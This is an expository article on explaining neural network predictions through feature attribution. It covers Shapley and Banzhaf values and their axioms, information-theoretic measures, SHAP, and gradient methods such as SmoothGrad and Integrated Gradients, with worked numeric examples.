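# Game theory and information theory in explaining neural network predictions

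## The attribution problem and the ideas it borrows

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. These parts are usually called features, and the list of scores is called an attribution. Features may be pixels or patches of an image, words of a text, or columns of a table, such as age and income. If a neural network labels a photograph "dog", the attribution might give high scores to the ears and muzzle and scores near zero to the lawn. A high score for the lawn would suggest that the network has learned a coincidental association from its training data.

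Much of the theory comes from cooperative game theory and information theory. Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it, and its best-known rule, the Shapley value, can divide a network's output among features. Information theory measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Integrated Gradients, a method based on calculus, adds up the network's derivatives and has a counterpart in game theory.

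One can treat a trained network as a function f that takes d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a single number f(x). For a classifier, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) interprets f(x) as the amount of evidence for one class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, a_d) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction, relative to a baseline input x′. The definition includes a baseline because people who blame an event on a cause compare it with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline stands for the absence of information. It can be a black image, for example, or zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word.

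Attribution is difficult because the definition leaves the meaning of "contribution" open. In a linear model, f(x) = b + Σ βᵢxᵢ, a natural choice is to use the average input μ as the baseline. Feature i then contributes βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), and the contributions add up to f(x) − f(μ). A deep network has no such fixed coefficients, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. The simplest substitute is occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records how far the output falls. But if either ear alone is enough for a high "dog" score, covering one ear doesn't change the score, and both ears get a contribution of zero. To detect their effect, a method has to test groups of features.

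### One prediction or the whole model, the model or the data

A local explanation covers a single output, such as one patient's diagnosis, and a global explanation covers the model's behavior over an entire dataset. Samek and colleagues give a local example in which a small neural network predicts that a batch of concrete will be weak. Low cement content and below-average age lower the predicted strength, and a large quantity of blast-furnace slag partly offsets them. Another batch could be weak for different reasons, so a ranking of ingredients for the whole model would not explain this prediction. Averaging local explanations sometimes gives a global one. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing* that the scores from SAGE, a global method, are the dataset average of the scores from LossSHAP, a local method that credits features for making a prediction more accurate.

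An attribution can also describe either the model or the data behind it, and researchers disagree more about this choice. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. An attribution that is true to the model gives body mass index a score of zero because the model does not use it, while one that is true to the data gives it some credit because it correlates with features the model does use.

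They think the right choice depends on the application. Someone refused a loan, for example, needs to know about the bank's particular model. They trained a model of loan default on data from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score, and reset up to ten features, one at a time, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster under the model-true ranking. This is weak evidence because the result was nearly guaranteed. In a linear model, the model-true score is exactly the change in output from resetting the feature.

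The loan test's result was therefore almost inevitable, but the result of a second experiment was less predictable. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by the data-true scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by the model-true scores, which is what a biologist choosing genes for further tests would want. However, using a less sparse model can provide some of the same benefit, because it spreads its weight, and therefore the model-true scores, over correlated genes.

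Neither kind of score automatically describes cause and effect in the world. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) stresses that most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference. The scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and studies rarely state those assumptions. For example, a high score for income in a mortality model does not mean that raising someone's income would lengthen their life.

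### Cooperative games

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a payoff function v. For every subset S of the players, called a coalition, v(S) is the amount its members could earn by working together. When player i joins S, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. With d players there are 2^d coalitions, including the empty one.

To turn a prediction into a game, let the features be the players:

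| Cooperative game | Image classifier | Sentiment network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players | Patches of a photograph | Words of a review |
| Coalition S | Patches left visible, the rest gray | Words left in place, the rest blank |
| Payoff v(S) | Score for "dog" on the partly gray photograph | Probability of "positive" for the partly blank review |
| Marginal contribution of i | Change in the score on uncovering patch i | Change in the probability on restoring word i |

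Suppose a network gives the two-word review "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.5 with both words blank, 0.3 with "not" alone, and 0.1 with "bad" alone. The marginal contribution of "not" is therefore −0.2 when it comes first and +0.6 when "bad" is already there. Any single score for "not" has to combine these two numbers somehow. The Shapley value averages them over all orders in which the players (the words) could join, which gives 0.2.

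The analogy has limits. In economics, the situation usually determines the payoff function, whereas an analyst has to construct one for a neural network, since most networks cannot run on half an image. Game theorists also usually set the payoff of the empty coalition to zero, but a network returns some score even for a blank input, so the amount to divide is the difference between the full and empty payoffs. Finally, much of game theory concerns whether players would accept a division or break away, but Covert and colleagues acknowledge that features have no equivalent of refusing to take part.

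### Measuring information in bits

The basic quantity of information theory is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome Y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right nine times in ten calls "heads". The probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Pointwise mutual information puts a number on what one particular observation x does to the probability of one particular outcome y:

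i(x; y) = log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y)]

If the coin landed heads, the call provided log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits of information. If it landed tails, the call provided log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits, which is negative because the call made the true outcome look less likely.

Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the average of these pointwise values over all possible outcomes. For the witness it is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits. Subtraction gives the same figure, since the toss had 1 bit of uncertainty before the call and 0.47 bits after it. The average is never negative, though individual values can be. For a network, X might be a patch of the image and Y the label. The pointwise value is then suited to explaining a single prediction, and the average to a global account of which patches matter.

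The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes from p with a code designed for q. A code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss, but over a long run the bent coin needs only 0.47 bits per toss, so the code wastes 0.53. The order of p and q matters, because a code designed for the bent coin wastes 0.74 bits per toss on a fair one. Mutual information is also a KL divergence. It is the average number of extra bits needed to record X and Y with a code that treats them as unrelated.

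D(p‖q) also gives a way to judge a coalition S. Let p be the network's label probabilities given the whole input, and q the probabilities given only the features in S. If D(p‖q) is small, those features are nearly enough to reproduce the prediction. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) prove a result of this kind: selecting features to maximize mutual information with the network's response is equivalent to choosing, for each input, the subset that gives the shortest average code for that response.

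### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and colleagues found 26 published methods that all work by removing features and recording the effect. They describe each method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behavior it measures, and how it summarizes the results.

Removal may mean setting pixels to zero, blurring them, filling the gap with values from other examples, or training a separate model for each subset of features. The measured behavior is often the output for one input, but it can also be the error on that input or on a whole dataset. This choice can change the sign of a feature's contribution. If a photograph shows a wolf and the network answers "dog", a patch that raises the "dog" score contributes positively to the output and negatively to accuracy.

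The summary is needed because nobody can read 2^d payoffs. Some methods pick out a small set of influential features; others give each feature a score. For "not bad", four of the scoring rules in the survey give these results:

| Summary | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the word from the full review | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Add the word to the blank review | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
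| Average payoff when the word is present | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Every row of the table uses the same network and payoffs, but "bad" comes out as helpful, harmful or irrelevant depending on the row. Only the Shapley values add up to the actual change in the output, from 0.5 to 0.7. The table shows that two attributions can disagree without either containing a mistake. Whether adding up to the output change is enough reason to prefer the Shapley values is a separate question.

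The choices are independent, so Covert and colleagues combined them freely to build and compare more than 60 new methods. Some well-known methods are closely related. For example, SHAP, probably the best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning, can share its removal rule and measured behavior with PredDiff, which removes features one at a time. The two then differ only in their summary. Integrated Gradients is not among the 26, because it follows small changes in the input and never removes a feature outright, but it still needs a baseline that somebody has to choose.

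### From 1953 to 2018

Lloyd Shapley wanted to put a value on the prospect of having to play a game, so that games could be treated as outcomes within larger games. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), he showed that three simple axioms determine that value uniquely. He and Robert Aumann later studied games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968) describes such games as models of mass phenomena in economics, and their book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974) develops the theory. Economists then used it to divide the cost of a project among participants with different demands.

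In 2001 the statisticians Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin used the Shapley value to divide the predictive power of a linear regression among its variables, fitting a separate model for each subset of the variables. Erik Štrumbelj and colleagues explained individual predictions in a similar way in 2009. This approach requires 1,024 models for just ten features. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko switched to a single model and filled in the missing features with random values.

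Two papers from 2017 brought these ideas to a much wider audience. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP. They defined a class of additive importance measures and showed that only one measure in that class has a certain set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and colleagues also worked from axioms when they proposed Integrated Gradients, and they pointed out that it corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs.

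The information-theoretic approach followed in 2018 with *Learning to Explain*, which trains a second neural network to select a fixed number of features for each input, using mutual information as the target. The method drops the assumption that contributions add up, so it can select two features that are informative only in combination, but it does not divide f(x) among the features.

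## The case for Shapley values

The Shapley value divides f(x) among the features, and the main argument for it is a uniqueness theorem. It is the only rule that meets four conditions on how to share credit, so anyone who accepts all four has to accept the Shapley value. Researchers accept the theorem but disagree about whether conditions that suit people sharing money also suit dividing credit among words or pixels.

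### The formula and a worked example

As a formula, the Shapley value φᵢ, feature i's average marginal contribution over all d! joining orders, is:

φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ_π [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here π runs over the orders, and P is the set of features ahead of i in the order π. Many orders put the same features ahead of i. Grouping them gives a second form of the same quantity, a weighted sum over the coalitions S that don't contain i:

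φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

As an example, take an invented network that scores the sentiment of the review "not very good", where positive numbers mean praise:

| Words present | none | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good | all three |
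| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −3 | 6 | −2 |

Three words can join in six orders. Each row below shows what every word adds at the moment it joins:

| Order | not | very | good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| not, good, very | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| very, good, not | −8 | 0 | 6 |
| good, not, very | −7 | 1 | 4 |
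| good, very, not | −8 | 2 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −4.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

The three averages sum to −2, the score of the full review. The coalition form gives the same averages with less repetition. For "not", the weights are 1/3 for adding it to the blank review, 1/6 for adding it to "very", 1/6 for adding it to "good" and 1/3 for adding it to both, so φ = (−1)/3 + (−1)/6 + (−7)/6 + (−8)/3 = −4.33. The effect of "not" ranges from −1 to −8 because it interacts with "good", and the average matches none of the individual effects.

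### Four axioms and one rule

The four conditions, or axioms, are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all features.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score.
- Null feature: a feature that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Linearity: if a payoff function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

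Shapley himself used three axioms. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) presents a version for students in which a single "carrier" axiom covers both completeness and null features. Under this axiom, any group that contains all the influential players divides the whole payoff among its members.

Averaging over orders satisfies the four axioms, as is easy to check. Completeness, for instance, holds because the entries in every row of the table above add up to −2, so their averages do too. Surprisingly, no other method satisfies all four. The proof works by breaking a game into very simple ones.

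For any nonempty set of features R, the unanimity game assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of R and 0 to every other coalition. The axioms determine each feature's score in this game. Features outside R never change a coalition's value, so they get zero. Features in R are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and completeness requires the scores to sum to 1. Each feature in R therefore gets 1/|R|.

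Any payoff function that starts from zero is a weighted sum of unanimity games. For the review "not bad" from the previous section, the payoffs measured from the blank review are −0.2 for "not" alone, −0.4 for "bad" alone and 0.2 for both. This game is the sum of −0.2 times the unanimity game for "not", −0.4 times the game for "bad", and 0.8 times the game for the pair. By linearity, "not" gets −0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.2 and "bad" gets −0.4 + 0.8/2 = 0, which are the Shapley values. Narahari proves that the weights are always unique, because there are 2^d − 1 non-empty coalitions and equally many unanimity games, and no unanimity game is a combination of the others. So the axioms fix the scores for every game.

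The critique *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) stresses that uniqueness depends on imposing all four axioms together, since dropping any one of them allows other rules. Without symmetry, an analyst could always add the words in reading order, which gives −1, 0 and −1, as in the first row of the table. Without the null-feature axiom, an analyst could give every feature an equal share of the total, which is −0.67 each in the example. Without linearity, an analyst could split the total equally among all features that ever change the payoff and give the rest zero. Several rules that people use drop completeness.

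### Young's version without linearity

Linearity is the least intuitive of the four axioms, and Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that the theorem can be proved without it. He kept completeness and symmetry and added strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's score not fall if the player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same from one game to another.

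Strong monotonicity implies that a feature's score depends only on its own marginal contributions. If a feature makes the same contributions in two games, its score in each game must be at least as high as in the other, so the two scores are equal. In the three-word game, "very" contributes 0 to the blank review, 0 to "not", 2 to "good" and 1 to "not good". Suppose another network scores "good" at 10 and "very good" at 12, but gives every other combination the same score as before. The contributions of "very" are unchanged, so it must still get 0.67.

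The null-feature axiom follows in two steps. In a game where every payoff is zero, symmetry and completeness give every feature zero. A null feature in any other game has the same marginal contributions as it would in the all-zero game, so it also gets zero.

The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of unanimity terms. If a feature is absent from one of the sets R, deleting that set's term leaves the feature's marginal contributions unchanged, so its score is the same as in the shorter game, where it is already known. The remaining features belong to every R. They are interchangeable, so they share equally whatever completeness leaves for them. Young's own proof is less direct because he considered only games in which two separate groups together always score at least the sum of their individual scores. Neural networks often violate that condition ("not" and "good" score −1 and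 4 apart but −3 together), but the simpler argument works for any payoff function.

Young remarked that requiring scores to depend on marginal contributions alone seems only slightly stronger than the null-feature axiom, and much weaker than that axiom and linearity combined. This strengthens the case for Shapley values, because a critic who finds linearity arbitrary must now reject symmetry, completeness, or the idea that a feature's score should depend only on what that feature adds.

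### Other averages of marginal contributions

Several rivals also average marginal contributions, but with different weights. Occlusion counts only the last contribution, and adding one feature to a blank input counts only the first. The Banzhaf value, which grew out of an index of power in voting, gives every coalition the same weight:

ψᵢ = (1/2^(d−1)) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

RISE, a method for images, hides random parts of the picture and averages the payoff whenever a given feature is visible. Covert and colleagues point out that this is half of the Banzhaf value, which would also subtract the average payoff when the feature is hidden. On the three-word game the rules compare as follows:

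| Rule | not | very | good | Sum | Axiom given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | −4.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | −2 | none |
| Remove one word | −8 | 1 | −1 | −8 | completeness |
| Add one word to nothing | −1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | completeness |
| Banzhaf value | −4.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | −1.75 | completeness |
| Average payoff when present | −1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | completeness, null feature |

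Single removal, single addition and the Banzhaf value all satisfy symmetry, linearity and the null-feature axiom, and they depend only on marginal contributions. Completeness is the only axiom that separates them from the Shapley value, so the case for preferring Shapley values over these three depends entirely on the case for requiring completeness.

Single removal and single addition each consider only one context per feature, which is why occlusion gave both of the dog's ears a score of zero in the earlier example. The Banzhaf value is a stronger alternative. It hardly differs from the Shapley value with three features, but the difference grows with the number of features, because the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally and most coalitions are medium-sized. With 101 features, about 96% of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of 40 to 60 other features. The Shapley value gives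 each coalition size the same total weight, so those sizes get about 21%. For a photograph, the Banzhaf value therefore mainly describes how the network behaves when about half the picture is gray.

The Banzhaf value satisfies an axiom called 2-efficiency instead of completeness. Under 2-efficiency, when two features are merged, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores. If "very good" is treated as one feature in the example, its Banzhaf value is 2.5, which equals 0.75 + 1.75. Its Shapley value is also 2.5, but the separate Shapley values add up to only 2.33, and merging the words also changes the Shapley value of "not" from −4.33 to −4.5. This is an advantage of the Banzhaf value because someone has to choose how to divide an input into features, and choices such as whether an image patch is 8 or 16 pixels wide are usually made for convenience.

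Shapley and Banzhaf values also differ in how they approximate the payoffs. An attribution defines a simple additive model, in which the score of any coalition is a constant plus the scores of its members. Covert and colleagues draw on earlier results in game theory to show that the Banzhaf values give the least-squares fit to all the payoffs, weighted equally. In the three-word game, the best constant for the Banzhaf model is 1.25, and its typical (root-mean-square) error over the eight payoffs is 1.7, compared with 2.2 for the Shapley values. But the Banzhaf model predicts −0.5 for the full review, which the network scores at −2. The Shapley values match the full review and the blank one exactly, with larger errors in between. They seem the better choice for explaining a single prediction, though Covert and colleagues say only that the preferable property may depend on the use.

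### How SHAP restates the axioms

Lundberg and Lee arrived at Shapley values through additive models of this kind. Their starting point is an explanation model

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ z′ᵢ

in which each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They showed that six existing methods fit this form, and they stated three properties that the coefficients φᵢ should have.

Local accuracy means that g equals f for the input being explained. If φ₀ is the output with every feature absent, this is completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input, such as a word that doesn't occur in the review, gets a score of zero. It differs from the null-feature axiom, which concerns features that are present but have no effect. Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity applied to models. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every context, that feature's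 score must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties. They concluded that a method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input, but it weights the copies by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values, and the resulting algorithm is called KernelSHAP.

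This version of the theorem leaves out symmetry, which Young's result needs but Lundberg and Lee considered redundant. Without symmetry, Shapley values are not the only possible method, because the reading-order rule also satisfies the three properties as Lundberg and Lee worded them. Its scores add up, absent words get nothing, and a word's score is a single marginal contribution, which cannot fall if all the word's contributions rise or stay the same. Few people would object to symmetry, and adding it back repairs the theorem.

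The properties also say nothing about the payoff function. SHAP values are the Shapley values of one particular choice,

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

which is the network's average output over inputs that share the known features x_S. With no features known, this is the average prediction, and with all of them known it is f(x). The scores therefore account for the distance between an average prediction and this one. Lundberg and Lee approximated the conditional average in practice, often by treating the features as independent, and different approximations can give different scores. The uniqueness theorem cannot settle which is right, because it applies only after someone has fixed v.

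### Models with several outputs

Many networks have more than one output. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) considered a network that predicts a person's age, sex and metabolic risk score from 75 blood and clinical measurements, using data on 15,931 people. Practitioners normally compute a separate set of SHAP values for each output. Because the outputs are related, one might hope for a joint rule in which, for example, the credit a cholesterol reading gets for metabolic risk depends partly on its effect on predicted age.

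Biccari and colleagues proved that if the four axioms apply to the whole list of outputs, no rule can move credit from one output to another. In a unanimity game, for example, every coalition containing a set of players R might have a value of some number of years in predicted age and zero in the other outputs. Completeness and symmetry give each member of R an equal share, so each share is also in years of age. Linearity extends this result to every other game.

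Every way around the theorem requires giving something up. An analyst can relax linearity, combine the outputs into a single number before dividing it, or state preferences among the outputs. Shapley's original theory avoided this problem because *A value for n-person games* assumed an objective utility that players can transfer to one another. Years of age and points of metabolic risk have no common unit, so anyone who wants one joint score per measurement has to choose how to convert between them.

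If the payoffs of two models differ by at most ε for every coalition, their Shapley values differ by at most 2ε. Models that behave alike therefore get similar explanations, provided they also behave alike when some features are missing.

### Axioms for financial text

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) considered the axioms from the user's perspective. They listed what a financial analyst would expect from an explanation of a language model and checked whether Shapley values meet those expectations. To calculate the values, they removed phrases by deleting them or replacing them with neutral ones.

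Most of their conditions concern monotonicity. If a phrase raises the output in every context, its score must not be negative. If one phrase always raises the output at least as much as an alternative in the same position, its score must be at least as high. If replacing feature A's neutral value always gives at least as high an output as replacing feature B's, A must score at least as high as B. If a phrase's effect in one model is at least as large as in another in every context, its score must be at least as high in the first model. They proved that Shapley values satisfy all of these.

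Chen and Guo illustrated the conditions with FinBERT, a language model adapted to financial news, whose sentiment score runs from −1 to 1. A sentence reporting "strong earnings for this quarter" scored 0.94, and a neutral version scored −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" received 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. When "stable" replaced "strong", the sentence scored 0.87, with 0.57 credited to "stable" and 0.34 to "earnings". Chen and Guo interpret this to mean that "stable" conveys little until the reader knows what is stable.

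In a second example, another language model sorted companies into sectors from one-line descriptions. These are its probabilities for Upstart, a lender that uses AI, with and without two key words:

| Words added to "The company is a leading marketplace" | Technology | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| AI | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| lending | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| AI and lending | 0.56 | 0.33 |

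For technology, "AI" gets a score of 0.55 and "lending" gets −0.22. For finance, they get −0.31 and 0.48. Because Shapley values are linear, we can explain why the model preferred technology to finance by subtracting the finance scores from the technology scores. Subtracting before rounding gives about 0.86 for "AI" and −0.71 for "lending".

An analyst might want to compare how much gross margin matters for Tesla with how much earnings matter for Amazon, but Shapley values don't support comparisons of different features across different models. Chen and Guo tried a natural condition that compares each feature's effect while the other feature is at its neutral value. It failed because the Shapley value also includes the feature's effect when both are present, which the condition doesn't limit.

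The proofs are sound, but they support a whole family of rules. Every condition listed above also holds for the Banzhaf value and for single removal, because both are averages of marginal contributions with fixed, non-negative weights that treat features alike. The conditions are therefore a good reason to use some average of this kind, but they don't justify requiring completeness. The examples are also hand-picked. The conditions apply only if an effect holds in every context, and for sentences with more than two phrases, Chen and Guo mostly infer this from financial common sense without testing it.

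Chen and Guo's most useful example is a wrong prediction. The model gave the Voleon Group, a hedge fund that trades with machine learning, a 64% probability of being a technology company and 14% of being a finance company. "Artificial intelligence and machine learning" contributed 0.50 toward technology and −0.20 toward finance, while "trading strategies" contributed only 0.06 toward finance. They concluded that the model is fairly insensitive to some financial terms and might need further training on financial text.

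### Whether the axioms suit a network

Completeness, the requirement that shares add up to the total, is easy to justify when people divide money, because they can't pay out more than the total and paying out less leaves some of it undivided. But the words in a review aren't owed a share of the model's output, and nothing is lost if their scores sum to −1.75 when the output is −2. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values as measures of importance in statistical models, finds no clear reason why importance should add up, particularly when features interact. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the objection and adds that forcing importance to add up may distort it when features are correlated.

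A model that multiplies its inputs shows the problem. Suppose f(x) = x₁x₂x₃, where the three features are independent and each averages zero. The expected output is zero if any feature is unknown, so the feature added last receives the entire payoff. Averaged over all orderings, each feature gets exactly one third of f(x), whatever its value. For the input (0.1, 10, 10), the 0.1 gets the same 3.33 as each 10. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* uses a result of this type to argue that the Shapley value fits additive models and is of limited use for others. The equal split tells the user of the model very little about this input, even if it can be defended as fair because no feature produces any payoff without the other two.

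Defenders can drop the language of fairness and treat completeness as bookkeeping. Biccari and colleagues interpret the scores as a decomposition of the prediction, which completeness guarantees they reconstruct exactly. This gives the scores a unit and a scale. *Feature Importance* asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. For a single prediction, it means 7.2 units of the output, out of a known total difference from the baseline. This answer is only partial, because 7.2 need not be the effect of any change one could make to the input. Adding "not" to some part of the example review changes the score by −1, −7 or −8, but never by −4.33.

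Linearity has a natural meaning in game theory. Narahari gives the example of a cricket match in which the toss matters. A player's expected payment should be the same whether the players agree on it before or after the toss. The closest equivalent for networks is an ensemble, whose output is a weighted average of several networks' outputs, and linearity seems reasonable there. Linearity also makes the scores informative for simple models. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* concedes that without it, a rule could give equal scores to every feature that affects a linear model's output, regardless of the coefficients.

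However, linearity does not help with the choice of output scale. In the "not bad" example, "bad" gets exactly zero if the payoff is the probability of a positive review. If the payoff is the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], "bad" gets −0.25 and "not" gets 1.10. Both attributions satisfy all four axioms and describe the same network, but "bad" counts against a positive review only on the log-odds scale.

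The null-feature axiom is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to features that change no payoff at all. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* considers SAGE, the global method that scores features by their predictive power. Under SAGE, a feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if it is independent of both the outcome and all the other features. A feature that adds no predictive power once the others are known can still get credit if it is correlated with them.

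*Feature Importance* also objects that nobody has explained why every subset of features should count. In an economic game, smaller coalitions matter because their members could break away, which features cannot do. Narahari notes that the Shapley value assumes all the players end up cooperating, and a network meets that condition because it received the whole input. The payoff of "very" alone is relevant only if the network's behavior on fragments of the input helps explain its behavior on the whole.

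Covert and colleagues argue that a single context hides redundancy and other interactions. They prefer the Shapley value as the most complete summary available because it takes all contexts into account and still divides the actual output. In Lundberg and Lee's user studies, SHAP values agreed with people's intuitions better than several earlier methods did. This supports the axioms as a description of how people assign credit, though an explanation can be intuitive without being informative about the network.

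These defenses are reasonable for breaking down one prediction into parts, but weaker if the user wants to know what a particular change would do. For example, the word "good" has a Shapley value of 1.67 in "not very good", which suggests that it makes the review more positive, but deleting it would raise the score from −2 to −1.

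## The case for gradients, and their link to game theory

Differentiating a network shows how its output responds to small changes in the input. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes and everything else stays fixed, and the gradient is the list of all d partial derivatives. Standard software computes it in one backward pass, however many features there are. The gradient is a poor attribution by itself, but adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input gives Integrated Gradients, which satisfies completeness and is closely related to the Shapley value.

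### The plain gradient, gradient times input, and SmoothGrad

The simplest gradient method for images colors each pixel by the size of its derivative. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, call the result a sensitivity map and note that such maps are noisy. The maps roughly follow the object but also highlight scattered pixels that look random to a person. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the derivatives fluctuate with tiny changes to the image, rather than because the network really depends on those pixels. They took one image, added noise too faint to see, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel as the original turned gradually into the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives changed sharply.

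SmoothGrad averages these fluctuations away by computing the gradient at n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

For the image classifier Inception v3, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues had to judge the maps by eye because nobody knows the correct attribution for a photograph, and a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate. The added noise also pushes some pixels outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps to these invalid images.

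Because an attribution should be an amount rather than a rate of change, many methods multiply the gradient by the input, much as a linear model multiplies each coefficient by its feature. But a pixel with value zero then always gets a score of zero, so if black is stored as 0, the map for a correctly recognized black ball on a white background never highlights the ball. The product can also show an edge from the photograph where the gradient has none.

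### Saturation

All three methods can fail completely on a very small network. Most networks contain units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and one such unit is enough for this example from Sundararajan and colleagues:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 changes the output by 1, and x is the only feature that could have caused the change. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with σ = 0.4 only about 0.6% of the noisy copies land on the slope below x = 1, so x gets a score of 0.006.

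This is called saturation. It also occurs with sigmoid functions, which map a score to a value between 0 and 1 and flatten out at both ends. Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into an axiom, Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom, as do guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, which sharpen image maps by discarding negative values on the way back through the network.

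### Integrating along a line

In the example, the gradient at x = 2 is zero but the gradient on the way there is not. Integrated Gradients therefore uses every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′), for t from 0 to 1

As t increases, all the features move at once. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

df(γ(t))/dt = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t))

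Now integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes f(x) − f(x′). The right side becomes a sum with one term per feature, and this term is the feature's score:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is completeness. This is the fundamental theorem of line integrals, which also holds for curved paths. In the saturation example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals f(x) − f(x′).

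The proof requires the derivatives to exist almost everywhere on the line. ReLU networks have kinks, but a line usually crosses a kink at a single point, which doesn't affect the integral. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give max(x₁, x₂) as an exception. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs entirely along the kink, so the scores are undefined.

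Software approximates the integral with an average over m points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Analysts can use completeness to check the approximation. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, the average needs more points. This checks only the arithmetic, since the scores add up for any baseline, including a bad one.

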